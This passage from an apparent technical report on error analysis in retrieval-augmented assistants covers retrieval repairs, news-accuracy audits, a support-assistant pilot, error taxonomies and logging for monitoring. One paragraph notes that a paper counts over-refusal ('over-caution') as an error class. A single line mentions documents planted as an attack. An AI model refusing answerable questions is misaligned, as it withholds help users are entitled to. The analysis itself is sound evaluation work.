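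Chong (2026), in *Three Sides of Retrieval*, ran experiments of this kind on an organisation's assistant for topics such as staff rules, procurement and travel. The collection had eight documents of 5 to 195 pages. There was one main repair for each side of the process:

- Documents: The system builds an index of headings and loads the full pages under any heading that matches the question.
- Queries: The system uses query decomposition.
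- Answers: A language model checks the answer for gaps and searches again if it finds any.

The repair to the documents helps with questions such as "What types of leave are there?" when annual, sick and home leave are in separate sections. Splitting the question into sub-questions or searching again after an answer check may not find them all, because both methods search the same chunks as before.

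One experiment tested all eight combinations of the heading index, the answer check and adding neighbouring chunks from the same section. With 24 questions and two models, this gave 384 answers. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The answer check improved the scores most, followed by the heading index, while adding neighbouring chunks made no significant difference. Both improvements were small compared with the differences between questions.

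Chong found no significant interactions between repairs, meaning no clear sign that one repair's effect depended on another, and concluded that their gains can be added together. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The reported effect sizes imply that Chong treated the 384 scores as independent, although they came from only 24 questions. Doing so counts differences in question difficulty as noise, which makes interactions harder to detect.

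In a second experiment, the heading index with the answer check scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than question splitting with the answer check. This suggests developers should consider repairing the document index before adding more elaborate searches, at least for long documents with clear headings.

The scoring may favour the repairs because the assistant wrote the reference answers with all its features switched on. A person then checked those answers for factual errors. A version with fewer features could lose points for leaving out something that only the full version included.

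Even if average scores add up, the number of errors removed may not. Suppose one repair removes 30% of errors and another independently removes 20%. Together they leave 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so they remove 44%, not 50%. Chong measured quality scores, not error counts, so the study can't show whether repairing the documents exposed faults in the generator, as seems to have happened in Leung and colleagues' pipeline.

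The answer check was the most effective repair but also the slowest. Answers took an average of 177 seconds with the check and 60 seconds with the heading index, so a developer might reserve the check for questions where a missing detail would have serious consequences.

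## Audits and field reports of assistants in use

An outside auditor puts questions to a finished product and grades the answers, so audits give a better picture than operators' reports of what the public receives. However, the auditor usually does not know what the assistant retrieved or which safeguards were active. Operators' reports explain more of the causes because an operator can also read the logs and replay a complaint step by step.

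### What 22 broadcasters found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

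The broadcasters had 271 journalists grade 2,709 answers. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, and they judged it by the facts on the day it was written. For each criterion, such as accuracy or sourcing, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then reviewed every problem rated significant, which guards against false alarms but not errors the journalists missed.

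Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%) and missing context (14%).

The 45% includes correct answers that cite no source or link to a page that doesn't contain the claim, so it is not the share of false answers. One assistant also accounts for much of the 45%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
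|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Accuracy varied much less between assistants, each of which had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is therefore the better guide to how often these assistants got the news wrong in mid-2025.

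The request to use one broadcaster's material may have increased the sourcing problems. When a journalist asked who the Pope was and requested sources from Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about Yle. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news. The EBU and BBC note that the assistants could still use other sources and lost no marks for doing so. But ordinary users seldom make such a request, and it can lead an assistant to cite a poor match. On the other hand, many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had more material than usual.

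The topic mattered as much as the choice of assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. After a disaster, many death tolls that were correct when published remain on the web. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

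### Outdated and overstated answers

Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. When asked who had won Portugal's parliamentary election, Copilot gave the 2024 results instead of those from May 2025. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

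These errors look alike to a user but probably have different causes. In the vaccine example, the search returned a page almost 20 years old. Copilot's answer about the Pope included the date of Francis's death, so the assistant had the decisive fact but failed to use it. Gemini described Trump's re-election as a possibility months after it had happened, even though it cited a White House page with the correct information. A date filter could have prevented the first error but probably not the other two.

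Some answers overstated a rule, as the models in Mohammadi's pilot did. Perplexity claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, although the ban covered only their sale and supply.

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations. In one, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. An answer checker that compares meanings could easily miss this change because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

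The assistants almost never abstained. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier study.

### Did the assistants improve?

In that earlier study, from December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers (The Decoder, *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*). Comparing that figure with the later 45% would be misleading, because the first study covered one broadcaster and one language. The EBU and BBC therefore compare only the BBC's answers from each round.

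| Share of BBC answers with a significant problem | December 2024 (362 answers) | May and June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating fact from opinion | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is probably too large to be due to chance. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 22 percentage points. For accuracy alone, the interval is about −1 to 13, so the assistants may not have made fewer factual errors. Gemini's accuracy improved a lot, but ChatGPT's and Perplexity's didn't improve.

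The rounds also differed in ways that could have biased the comparison in either direction. The BBC first tested ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro, then switched to free versions, which may have hidden some progress. But the broadcasters had to agree on the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer questions about breaking news, which assistants handle badly.

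A new round of the international audit had probably not appeared by the summer of 2026. That July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a smaller Polish replication by the readership research company she works for. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 60 questions each and found significant problems in 46% of answers, sourcing problems in 27% and accuracy problems in 19%. These rates seem to match the international results closely.

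The match on sourcing is misleading, however, because the 27% is an average for the two assistants other than Gemini. Gemini's results have the remark "no sources" instead of a percentage, whereas the EBU and BBC counted a missing source as a problem. The results for individual assistants also differ. ChatGPT had significant problems in 55% of its Polish answers, compared with 36% in the international study.

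The Polish test also covered subjects other than news. Answers had a significant problem 33% of the time for material from national newspapers, 44% for local newspapers, 60% for specialist magazines on subjects such as health and building, and 67% for upmarket women's magazines. These figures are imprecise because each assistant's 60 questions were spread over four subjects, but they suggest that assistants may do worse on practical advice than on national news.

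How a test defines failure can change its headline figure far more than which assistant it tests. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that used over 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so both figures depend on how closely that model's judgements match people's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to review the underlying data.

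### Answers that change from day to day

Auditors who ask each question only once can't tell whether an assistant is always wrong about something or wrong only on some days. To test for this, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026 and labelled the answers by hand (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

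Many of the answers were accurate, and no assistant repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the assistants repeatedly gave outdated facts and unclear sources, and they presented rules that apply in only one of the UK's four nations as if they applied across the UK.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, gives examples from the five assistants (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok). Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave an asylum support rate of £8.86 a week as current, more than a year after it had risen to £9.95.

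On 4 August, Gemini gave a wrong figure for the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. Both inputs were genuine, so checking them against the sources would not have revealed the mistake.

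Suppose one assistant always gets the same two of 20 questions wrong, while another gets each question wrong on one day in ten. A one-day audit would find about two errors for either assistant. The developer of the first can investigate those two questions, but a list of the day's errors is much less useful for the second. A user who checked one of the second assistant's answers yesterday also can't rely on getting the same answer today. If its errors are independent, the second assistant would answer about 41% of the questions wrong at least once over five days.

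Outsiders can't easily tell why an assistant's answer to the same question changes. Random sampling may produce different words, the search may return different pages, or the company may have updated the product. The assistant may also search on one day and answer from what the model learned in training on another. Asking the question several times within an hour would help narrow down the cause, because new web pages and product updates are unlikely to explain differences over such a short period.

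Publishing a correction may not stop assistants from giving misinformation. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it published articles about that material.

### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which might be expected to make fewer errors because they search curated collections for professionals. The companies' marketing had promised to avoid or eliminate invented citations. The researchers asked over 200 questions and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

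The legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. They did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped, but far less than the advertising implied. In one answer, LexisNexis's assistant applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The old judgment is a real source, so checking that a link to it works would not reveal the error.

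Some of the questions deliberately included a false premise, so the rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would get a wrong answer in ordinary work. The tests also date from 2024, and the products may have changed since.

### Objections to the audits

Companies can object that audits cover models they have already replaced. By the time the EBU and BBC published their results, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, although Gemini's free version still used the same model. The EBU and BBC reply that free versions had changed less than paid ones and that careful human grading takes time. The objection is stronger now, so their 45% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current assistants. Full Fact's test shows that assistants still give outdated answers in 2026, but it used different questions, so it can't show whether such answers have become rarer.

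Critics also complain that auditors choose hard questions, which is true of part of the legal test but hardly of the broadcasters' study. The EBU and BBC ignored difficulty and chose the audience questions that the most broadcasters had published something about, which should have made the evidence easier to find. The British consumer organisation Which? likewise put 40 common questions about subjects such as money, law and health to six AI tools in September 2025, and still found a worrying number of inaccurate and misleading statements.

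The lack of a human baseline is a harder objection to answer. Journalists working under time pressure would also make mistakes, and the broadcasters' study did not measure how many. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations make such errors, but reply that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. That reply concerns accountability and doesn't establish who makes more errors. Mixing a few hundred answers by journalists into those being graded would have provided a comparison and reduced any bias arising from the broadcasters' competition with the assistants for audiences.

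A conventional search engine can serve as a baseline too. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study, gave eight search assistants excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The study used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results, yet the assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. This is strong evidence that they were bad at identifying sources, though few people use an assistant for that task.

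Audits give little information about the causes of errors. A wrong citation may show that a page was old or that the assistant misread it, but it can't show whether a better page was in the index or whether the reranker discarded it. Finding that out requires error counts from inside the pipeline. The EBU and BBC set out to measure how common the problems were, which their study can do without explaining them.

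### A support assistant at a Romanian agency

Operators can trace an error further. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for the technical support team at AFIR, the Romanian agency that finances rural investments. It searches about 25,000 chunks of text, nearly all from resolved support tickets, and drafts answers and database corrections. A technician reviews each correction and carries it out. Because the tickets contain personal data, the assistant runs on the agency's own hardware and uses fairly small models.

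Mușetoiu's regular test had 21 questions and 27 conditions that a program could check, such as whether an answer cited a source. One version of the assistant met 20 of these conditions, and the next met 23. Late in the pilot, he replayed two real incidents from the support queue and found three defects that the regular test had missed.

The first problem concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Nobody had set its size, so the server used a default of about 4,000 tokens. The instructions took up about 2,000, and the retrieved chunks often pushed the prompt over the limit. The server then cut off the beginning of the prompt without warning, which removed the instructions and the highest-ranked documents and left the lower-ranked ones.

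As a result, the assistant ignored its rules, introduced itself despite instructions not to, and once answered in the wrong language. Mușetoiu had blamed the weakness of a small model, but the symptoms disappeared when he set the window size. A developer who believed the first explanation might have added more instructions, lengthening the prompt and causing the server to cut even more. A log of the chunks sent to the server would not have revealed the fault either, because the server cut the text afterwards, so the developer has to record what the model receives.

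The second defect was a side effect of a successful safeguard. The assistant combined keyword and embedding search with a rule that favoured official documents for questions about procedures. Together, these measures had raised the score on the regular test from 62% to 81%. But in one incident, the support team had already resolved a ticket from someone else who had made almost the same complaint weeks earlier. The embedding search ranked that ticket first or second, but the wording of the new complaint triggered the rule, which moved eight chunks from manuals above the ticket, and the assistant left it out of its answer. Mușetoiu now reserves places at the top of the context for the top embedding search results.

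The other incident required a database change, but the tickets contained no script for it. The model adapted a script for a different change and invented a table name. This is the near-miss problem from the tests with missing evidence, but here the script could have damaged records if the technician had run it. The revised instructions allow the model to reuse a script only for the same field. Otherwise, it must present the closest earlier cases, explain that they don't match and refer the question to the database team.

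After these and other repairs, the assistant met all 27 conditions and passed 21 new checks for leaked names, but its answers were still incomplete. In 73% of the tickets that contained a script, the chunk describing the problem included none of the script, so the retriever could find the problem without its solution. Mușetoiu checked answers to 27 such tickets and found that they contained 46% of the important table and procedure names from the real solution. When he passed the whole ticket to the generator instead of one chunk, the figure rose to 83%. The regular test gave a perfect score both before and after this repair, so it could no longer detect even a large improvement.

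Two measures meant to improve the system also caused damage that was hard to detect. One was a program that replaced usernames in the tickets with placeholders to protect personal data. It wrongly treated two common Romanian words as usernames and replaced them throughout the collection for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 chunks. Nobody noticed the error until one of these chunks appeared in a search result.

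The other measure was training the embedding model on support tickets. This raised recall in the first ten results from 66% to 85% for tickets but lowered it from 88% to 85% for official documents. Mușetoiu presents the loss as a general warning, and he noticed it only after building a separate test for documents. That test had 126 questions, so the drop is about four questions and could be chance, although the other metrics also fell. Training on questions about both tickets and documents restored the document results and kept nearly all of the gain for tickets.

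Mușetoiu also used a very large model as a judge, running it overnight because the agency's hardware was too slow for it during the day. His first grading instructions compared the assistant's answer with what the technician had done. The judge therefore penalised the assistant for proposing a correction instead of carrying it out, and reported hallucinations in 60% of answers. Human reviewers found the mistake. They upheld about 76% of the first 21 verdicts the judge gave under new instructions. The judge found outright disagreement with the real solution on five tickets, and reviewers overturned three of those verdicts.

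Two real incidents exposed defects that the 21 test questions had not, which gives some support to Barnett and colleagues' view that a system can be validated only in operation. But the same person built the assistant, chose the incidents and evaluated the repairs, and the pilot had no formal user study. Two incidents are also too few to show how many of the technicians' everyday requests end in a wrong draft.

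## Ways of classifying the errors, compared

Suppose the assistant answers the three-part question about parental leave with "12 weeks, and your manager approves it." The figure is out of date, the answer leaves out part-time staff, and neither handbook names an approver. A developer who wants to count such errors has to classify them, and the published schemes would classify this answer quite differently.

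Some schemes classify what the user sees, while others classify its cause. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) calls a clear violation on a single question a failure, and a root cause behind one or more failures a fault. For example, leaving an outdated 2024 handbook in the collection is one fault, but it can cause wrong answers about parental leave, sick leave and notice periods. The paper groups failures on which the retriever behaved very similarly and treats each group as one fault. This method would probably count the old handbook as three faults, because the three questions lead to different chunks.

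### What a scheme can sort on

Sorting errors by stage shows a developer which component to examine. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines a retrieval failure as a case where no retrieved chunk comes from the passage marked as correct, and a generation failure as a case where the evidence was available but the answer doesn't match the reference. These rules are easy to apply to a benchmark that supplies the correct passage for every question, but in a working assistant somebody has to find that passage first.

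Symptoms are easier to record, but one symptom can have several causes. In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tested this with 500 questions. Replacing the top retrieved document with a worse one lowered the RAGAS faithfulness score from 0.88 to 0.71, and switching to a weaker generator lowered it to 0.74. A developer who saw only the drop couldn't tell which component had got worse. A score that rates the retrieved documents without considering the answer separated the two cases, falling from 0.92 to 0.59 with the worse document but only to 0.89 with the weaker generator.

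LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, a guide for developers who use the company's software, lists symptoms and fixes for 13 problems. Here too, the symptoms overlap. When answers to the same question change, the cause may be conflicting document versions or a badly managed cache.

An input type, unlike a stage or a symptom, also applies to questions that the assistant answered correctly, so a developer can calculate an error rate for each type. The developer can also subdivide the types, for example using Yang and colleagues' six types of document conflict, but can't tell from the input type which component to repair.

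A scheme can also sort errors by the repair they need or the harm they do. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) assigns a severity to types of retrieval failure, such as "medium" for an outdated index. That rating applies to the whole class, although an outdated page about canteen hours does far less harm than one about notice periods. A developer needs a severity rating for each error to decide which to fix first.

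### The seven failure points

Many later schemes build on the list by Barnett and colleagues:

1. Missing content: The documents don't contain the answer, but the assistant may give one anyway.
2. Missed top-ranked documents: The document with the answer ranks too low for the system to return it.
3. Not in context: The system retrieves the document but drops it before the generator receives it.
4. Not extracted: The generator receives the answer but fails to pick it out.
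5. Wrong format: The generator ignores an instruction to produce, say, a table.
6. Incorrect specificity: The answer is too general or too detailed for the user's needs.
7. Incomplete: The answer omits information that the generator received.

Barnett and colleagues drew the list from work on three assistants. For the one they describe in most detail, they asked 1,000 biomedical questions and checked the answers with an automated evaluation. They then inspected every answer it marked as inaccurate, along with 40 other issues. The list shows which failures can occur, but they don't report how often each one did or whether two people would assign the same failure point to an error.

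The first four points follow the pipeline and the last three describe the answer, so a labeller may be unsure which one to choose. If the generator receives the paragraph on part-time staff but doesn't use it, the error fits both "not extracted" and "incomplete". *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) divides the limitations of such systems into problems within a component and problems in how components interact, but a labeller would still need a rule for overlapping cases.

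*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supplies such rules by checking for the failure points in a fixed order and giving each wrong answer a single label. The program first looks for answers to questions that the documents can't answer, then for formatting errors, and then for problems with retrieval. The order affects the counts. If the search misses the evidence and the generator also formats its wrong answer badly, the program records only a formatting error, even if it could still read the answer.

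Their tool also shows how questions move from one failure point to another when a developer changes the pipeline, which helps separate new generator errors from ones that earlier faults had hidden.

### Classes that match repairs

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, chose their classes by what a program could do about each error. Their system repairs wrong answers from assistants that search and reason in several steps. It checks for the four classes in this order:

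| Class | When it applies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | The answer means the same as the reference but has different wording | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning error | The evidence is sufficient, but the model draws a wrong conclusion | Keep the evidence and reason again from the first wrong step |
| Retriever error | The evidence is insufficient although the search query was sound | Rephrase the query and fetch more documents |
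| Search error | The evidence is insufficient because faulty reasoning led to bad queries | Make a new plan and search again from the first bad query |

The diagnosing model decides whether a query was sound by checking where the names in it came from. Suppose an employee asks who approves leave in the department that runs payroll. If the assistant assumes without evidence that this is HR and searches for HR's approver, that is a search error. If the documents had named HR and the search still found nothing useful, it would be a retriever error.

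With one 8-billion-parameter model, Doctor-RAG repaired 20% to 23% of the wrong answers from three assistants, compared with 10% to 17% when the assistants started again. Classifying the errors contributed to this improvement. On the hardest of three question sets, the four specific repairs raised exact-match accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, while a single generic repair raised it by only 6.3.

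Some of the classes are less useful outside a benchmark. "27 years old" is a format error if the reference answer is "27", but no user would complain about it. The repair for this class also generates at least ten versions of the answer and succeeds if any of them matches, which an assistant can't do for a user who expects one answer. There is also no class for information that the documents don't contain. The diagnosing model is given a reference answer, told to accept it as correct, and asked to find why the assistant didn't reach it.

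### Three tiers and twelve modes

Guo's scheme, which draws on more than 150 papers, has three tiers with four failure modes in each. The middle tier, augmentation, covers the step where the system combines the retrieved text and the instructions into a prompt.

| Retrieval | Augmentation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance miss: documents are on the topic but lack the needed fact | Context overflow: text is cut off or overlooked because there is too much | Faithfulness violation: the answer departs from its sources |
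| Coverage gap: the collection lacks the answer | Instruction dilution: instructions lose influence in a long prompt | Parametric override: the model uses its own knowledge and ignores the documents |
| Recency lag: documents are outdated | Cross-document contradiction: documents disagree and nothing resolves it | Reasoning failure: the model fails to combine the right evidence |
| Granularity mismatch: documents are too general or too detailed | Redundancy saturation: near-duplicates fill the prompt | Format compliance: the content is right but the format is wrong |

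The augmentation tier is a useful addition. At the Romanian agency, for example, the server silently cut the beginning off long prompts, which fits "context overflow" exactly. Only 29 of 153 papers cover this tier, whereas 84 discuss relevance misses. These numbers measure researchers' attention, so they can't show how often each error occurs. Guo also gives a "production frequency" for each mode but doesn't explain which systems the figures came from or who counted the errors, so they are no basis for deciding what to repair first.

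The generation classes overlap. Guo ran RAGAS on 400 answers in which experts had confirmed a faithfulness violation, and it flagged only 36.8% of them. Of the answers it missed, 38% were cases of parametric override and 21% were reasoning errors. The scheme has separate classes for both, so two careful labellers could assign the same answer to different classes.

### One wrong answer under five schemes

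To classify the answer "12 weeks, and your manager approves it", the developer needs the log. Suppose it shows that the retriever found the leave paragraphs from both handbooks and the 2026 paragraph on part-time staff. The reranker, which the developer had recently added as a safeguard, dropped the 2026 leave paragraph and passed the other two to the model. The prompt included an instruction to use only the handbooks.

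| Scheme | "12 weeks" | Part-time staff left out | "Your manager approves it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Not in context | Incomplete, or not extracted | Missing content |
| Jiao and colleagues | Retriever error | Reasoning error | Retriever error |
| Guo | Recency lag | Reasoning failure is the closest fit | Coverage gap, plus a generation class |
| LlamaIndex | Conflicting document versions, or a missing date filter | Poor synthesis of correct chunks | Chunks that look relevant but lack the answer |
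| Input type | Documents disagree | Several parts | Missing evidence |

Barnett and colleagues' label for the "12 weeks" answer identifies the step that dropped the current paragraph, which suggests passing more chunks to the generator. Guo's label identifies the age of the paragraph that did reach the generator, which suggests withdrawing the old handbook. Both changes could help, but only withdrawing the handbook permanently removes the outdated figure.

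The case of the invented approver shows how a label can lead to a useless repair. Doctor-RAG's rules classify this as a retriever error, because the evidence was insufficient and the query was sound. The system would then rephrase the query and search again for a name that nobody has written down. Guo's scheme needs two labels here, one for the gap in the documents and one for the generator filling it with an invented name. The second could be either "faithfulness violation" or "parametric override".

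A scheme that allows only one label per answer would lose most of this information. In RAGExplorer, the check for missing content applies only if the reference answer is "insufficient information". The employee's question is partly answerable, so the program would move on to the other checks and never record the invented approver.

None of the schemes' labels records that the reranker was a new safeguard, or that the instruction to use only the handbooks had failed.

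### Choices in designing a scheme

Labelling each part of an answer separately may be better than giving the whole answer one label. It takes longer, but with one label per answer, an answer with three errors counts the same as an answer with one.

A developer also has to choose whether to record only the earliest fault in each wrong answer or every fault. Suppose that among 100 wrong answers, 60 have a retrieval fault and 50 have a generation fault, so 10 have both. Perfect retrieval would leave at least 50 wrong answers, but a developer who recorded only the earliest fault would count 40 generation errors and could expect only 40 wrong answers to remain. Recording every fault counts all 50 generation faults, although it still misses errors that the generator will make only once it receives the evidence.

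Mutually exclusive classes are easier to count because their counts add up to the total number of errors. They work well if they are all based on the same property, such as where the fault began. Barnett and colleagues' list mixes two properties, where the fault began and what the answer looks like, so a labeller has to choose between them. Recording each property in a separate field, with its own exclusive classes, would solve this.

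Researchers can fix the classes in advance or derive them from the errors they find. Fixed classes allow comparisons between systems and over time, but they can miss new kinds of error. A reasonable compromise is to keep the classes fixed, add one for "other", and read those cases regularly to see whether a new class is needed. Classes can also be specific to one system. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) uses classes that fit its own pipeline, which matches facts in the form of typed triples. Among the errors in that matching step, 41% were "type mismatches" and 36% were "triple gaps". These classes are useful to the system's developers but don't apply to an assistant that doesn't use triples.

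A classification also needs to cover errors that safeguards cause. Aghajani Asl and colleagues separate failures of the retriever and generator from failures of the logic they had added around them. This division doesn't show whether an added step caused an error or failed to prevent one, and a developer would respond differently to each.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) has a class for over-refusal, which it calls over-caution. The paper orders its classes by measured frequency, but the percentages are shares of different totals. Wrong answers with sources attached made up about 2% of all answers, while the 11% for over-caution is the share of one product's abstentions that carried citations. Some of those abstentions may also have been correct, because a cited passage can be related to a question without answering it.

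### How to test a scheme

A classification scheme needs written decision rules, because the names of classes can mislead. In Barnett and colleagues' list, "missing content" means that the documents don't contain the answer, while *Engineering the RAG Stack* uses the term for an answer that the documents contain but the search fails to find. Two teams that report the same rate of "missing content" could therefore need different repairs, one to its documents and the other to its search.

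Written rules can also contradict each other. Jiao and colleagues state that the earliest error determines the class, but also that a case is a retriever error if at least one sound query failed to find the evidence. If the assistant sends a bad query and then a sound one that fails to find the evidence, the case is a search error under the first rule and a retriever error under the second. Their diagnosing model had the most trouble telling these two classes apart.

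The next step is for two people to label the same errors without seeing each other's labels or those of a judge model. The developer should then calculate Cohen's kappa for each class, because overall agreement can be high even when the two people apply one class inconsistently. Suppose they label 200 errors. One person assigns 12 to "caused by a safeguard" and the other assigns 10, but only 6 errors are in both sets. They still agree on 95% of the errors, because both leave 184 out of the class, but kappa is only 0.52. That kappa is also imprecise because the class has so few cases, so the test should include extra examples of rare classes.

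The existing schemes have little evidence of this kind. Leung and colleagues counted errors with an automatic classifier that agreed only moderately with their own labels for the stage where each error occurred. Doctor-RAG's diagnosing model matched a larger model's labels in 81.3% of 3,131 cases, but the two models could share the same mistakes. Always choosing "retriever error" would have matched the larger model's labels in 52% of cases. Agreement was 95% for format errors and 62% for search errors.

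Developers can also create faults on purpose, so that they know the right label in advance. They might remove a needed chunk or switch to a weaker generator, then check whether labellers identify the change. Guo gave practitioners a pipeline with two such faults. Three of the 11 people who had RAGAS scores found both, compared with 4 of the 10 who had no scores. The groups are too small to show that the scores did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. With real errors, a developer can test a suspected cause by changing it and generating the answer again. Tian and colleagues' tool lets users do this by removing a distracting chunk to see whether the answer changes.

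Finally, the classes should lead to different repairs. Doctor-RAG repaired 22.1% of the answers where its diagnosis matched the larger model's label, and 10.5% of the others. This gap may exaggerate the value of a correct diagnosis, because errors that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. Jiao and colleagues therefore repeated the repair on the 587 misdiagnosed answers with each set of labels. The success rate was 17.2% with the original labels and 19.8% with the larger model's, a difference of about 15 answers.

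Even this small gain is uncertain, because the 17.2% and the earlier 10.5% appear to describe the same 587 answers with the same wrong labels, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the gain. The gain is small partly because 62% of the misdiagnoses confused retriever errors with search errors, and the repairs for both involve searching again with new queries. A developer who would respond to both the same way could merge the two classes. The distinction between reasoning errors and the other classes seems more useful, since correct labels raised the success rate for reasoning errors from 33.3% to 39.0%.

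### A minimal record for each error

No single scheme covers everything a developer needs, but a short record can combine several. The one below has six fields, based on the schemes above. The combination is untested, so anyone who adopts it should first have two people apply it to a sample of old errors.

In the handbook example, suppose the developer runs the question again without the reranker and the assistant answers "16 weeks". The three errors would then look like this:

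| Field | "12 weeks" | Part-time staff left out | "Your manager approves it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input type | Documents disagree | Several parts | Missing evidence |
| First faulty stage | Documents | Generation | Generation |
| Symptom | Outdated figure | Missing part | Invented fact |
| Safeguard and what it did | Reranker: caused the error | None against omissions | Instruction to use only the handbooks: failed to prevent the error |
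| Severity | High | Medium | Low |
| Version | October 2026 set-up | October 2026 set-up | October 2026 set-up |

The stage field lists the documents as one place where an error can start, an option that Leung and colleagues' scheme leaves out. The documents count as faulty if they contain a false or outdated statement that the assistant can't recognise as false or outdated. Missing information doesn't count, because the assistant can report that it is missing. Errors from planted documents can be recorded in the same field, with the attack noted as the reason.

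The safeguard field needs at least three values: the safeguard failed to prevent the error, uncovered it, or caused it. Without a second run, the developer should enter "unknown", because the log would show that the reranker dropped a paragraph but not whether the answer depended on it.

Severity depends on what the user could lose by acting on the answer. An employee who believes "12 weeks" may return to work a month early, while one who asks the wrong person for approval will probably just be sent to someone else. Severity ratings are judgements, so the developer should define each level in writing and check whether raters agree on them as well.

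The version field should identify the model, the prompt, the document index and the safeguard settings, because a change to any of them can make an old label misleading. LlamaIndex also recommends saving the question, the retrieved chunks with their scores, and the final prompt for every failed answer. A second labeller can then check the record even if the 2024 handbook is no longer in the collection.

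## Monitoring the errors that remain

A developer can fill in a record like this only if the assistant stored enough information when it gave the answer. A set of old errors, however well labelled, doesn't show how often such errors still happen. Monitoring therefore has to preserve the evidence needed to trace individual errors and keep measuring error rates as the documents, questions and models change.

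Developers have little official guidance on monitoring the remaining errors. In March, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and 87 papers. The paper lists unsolved problems instead of giving instructions, including the lack of agreed standards for what to measure and how. Developers therefore have to work out most of the procedure from statistics and past failures.

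### What to log

| Log entry | What a developer can find out later |
|---|---|
| The question, earlier turns of the conversation and the rewritten search query | Whether the rewriting lost part of the question |
| The version of each document and of the index | Whether the 2026 handbook was in the collection that day |
| The chunks retrieved, with their scores, and the chunks passed on | Whether the search missed the evidence or the reranker discarded it |
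| The exact prompt that reached the model | Whether the server cut off part of it |
| The draft and the final answer | Whether the generator or the answer checker introduced "12 weeks" |
| What each safeguard did, even if it did nothing | Whether a safeguard missed the error or never ran |
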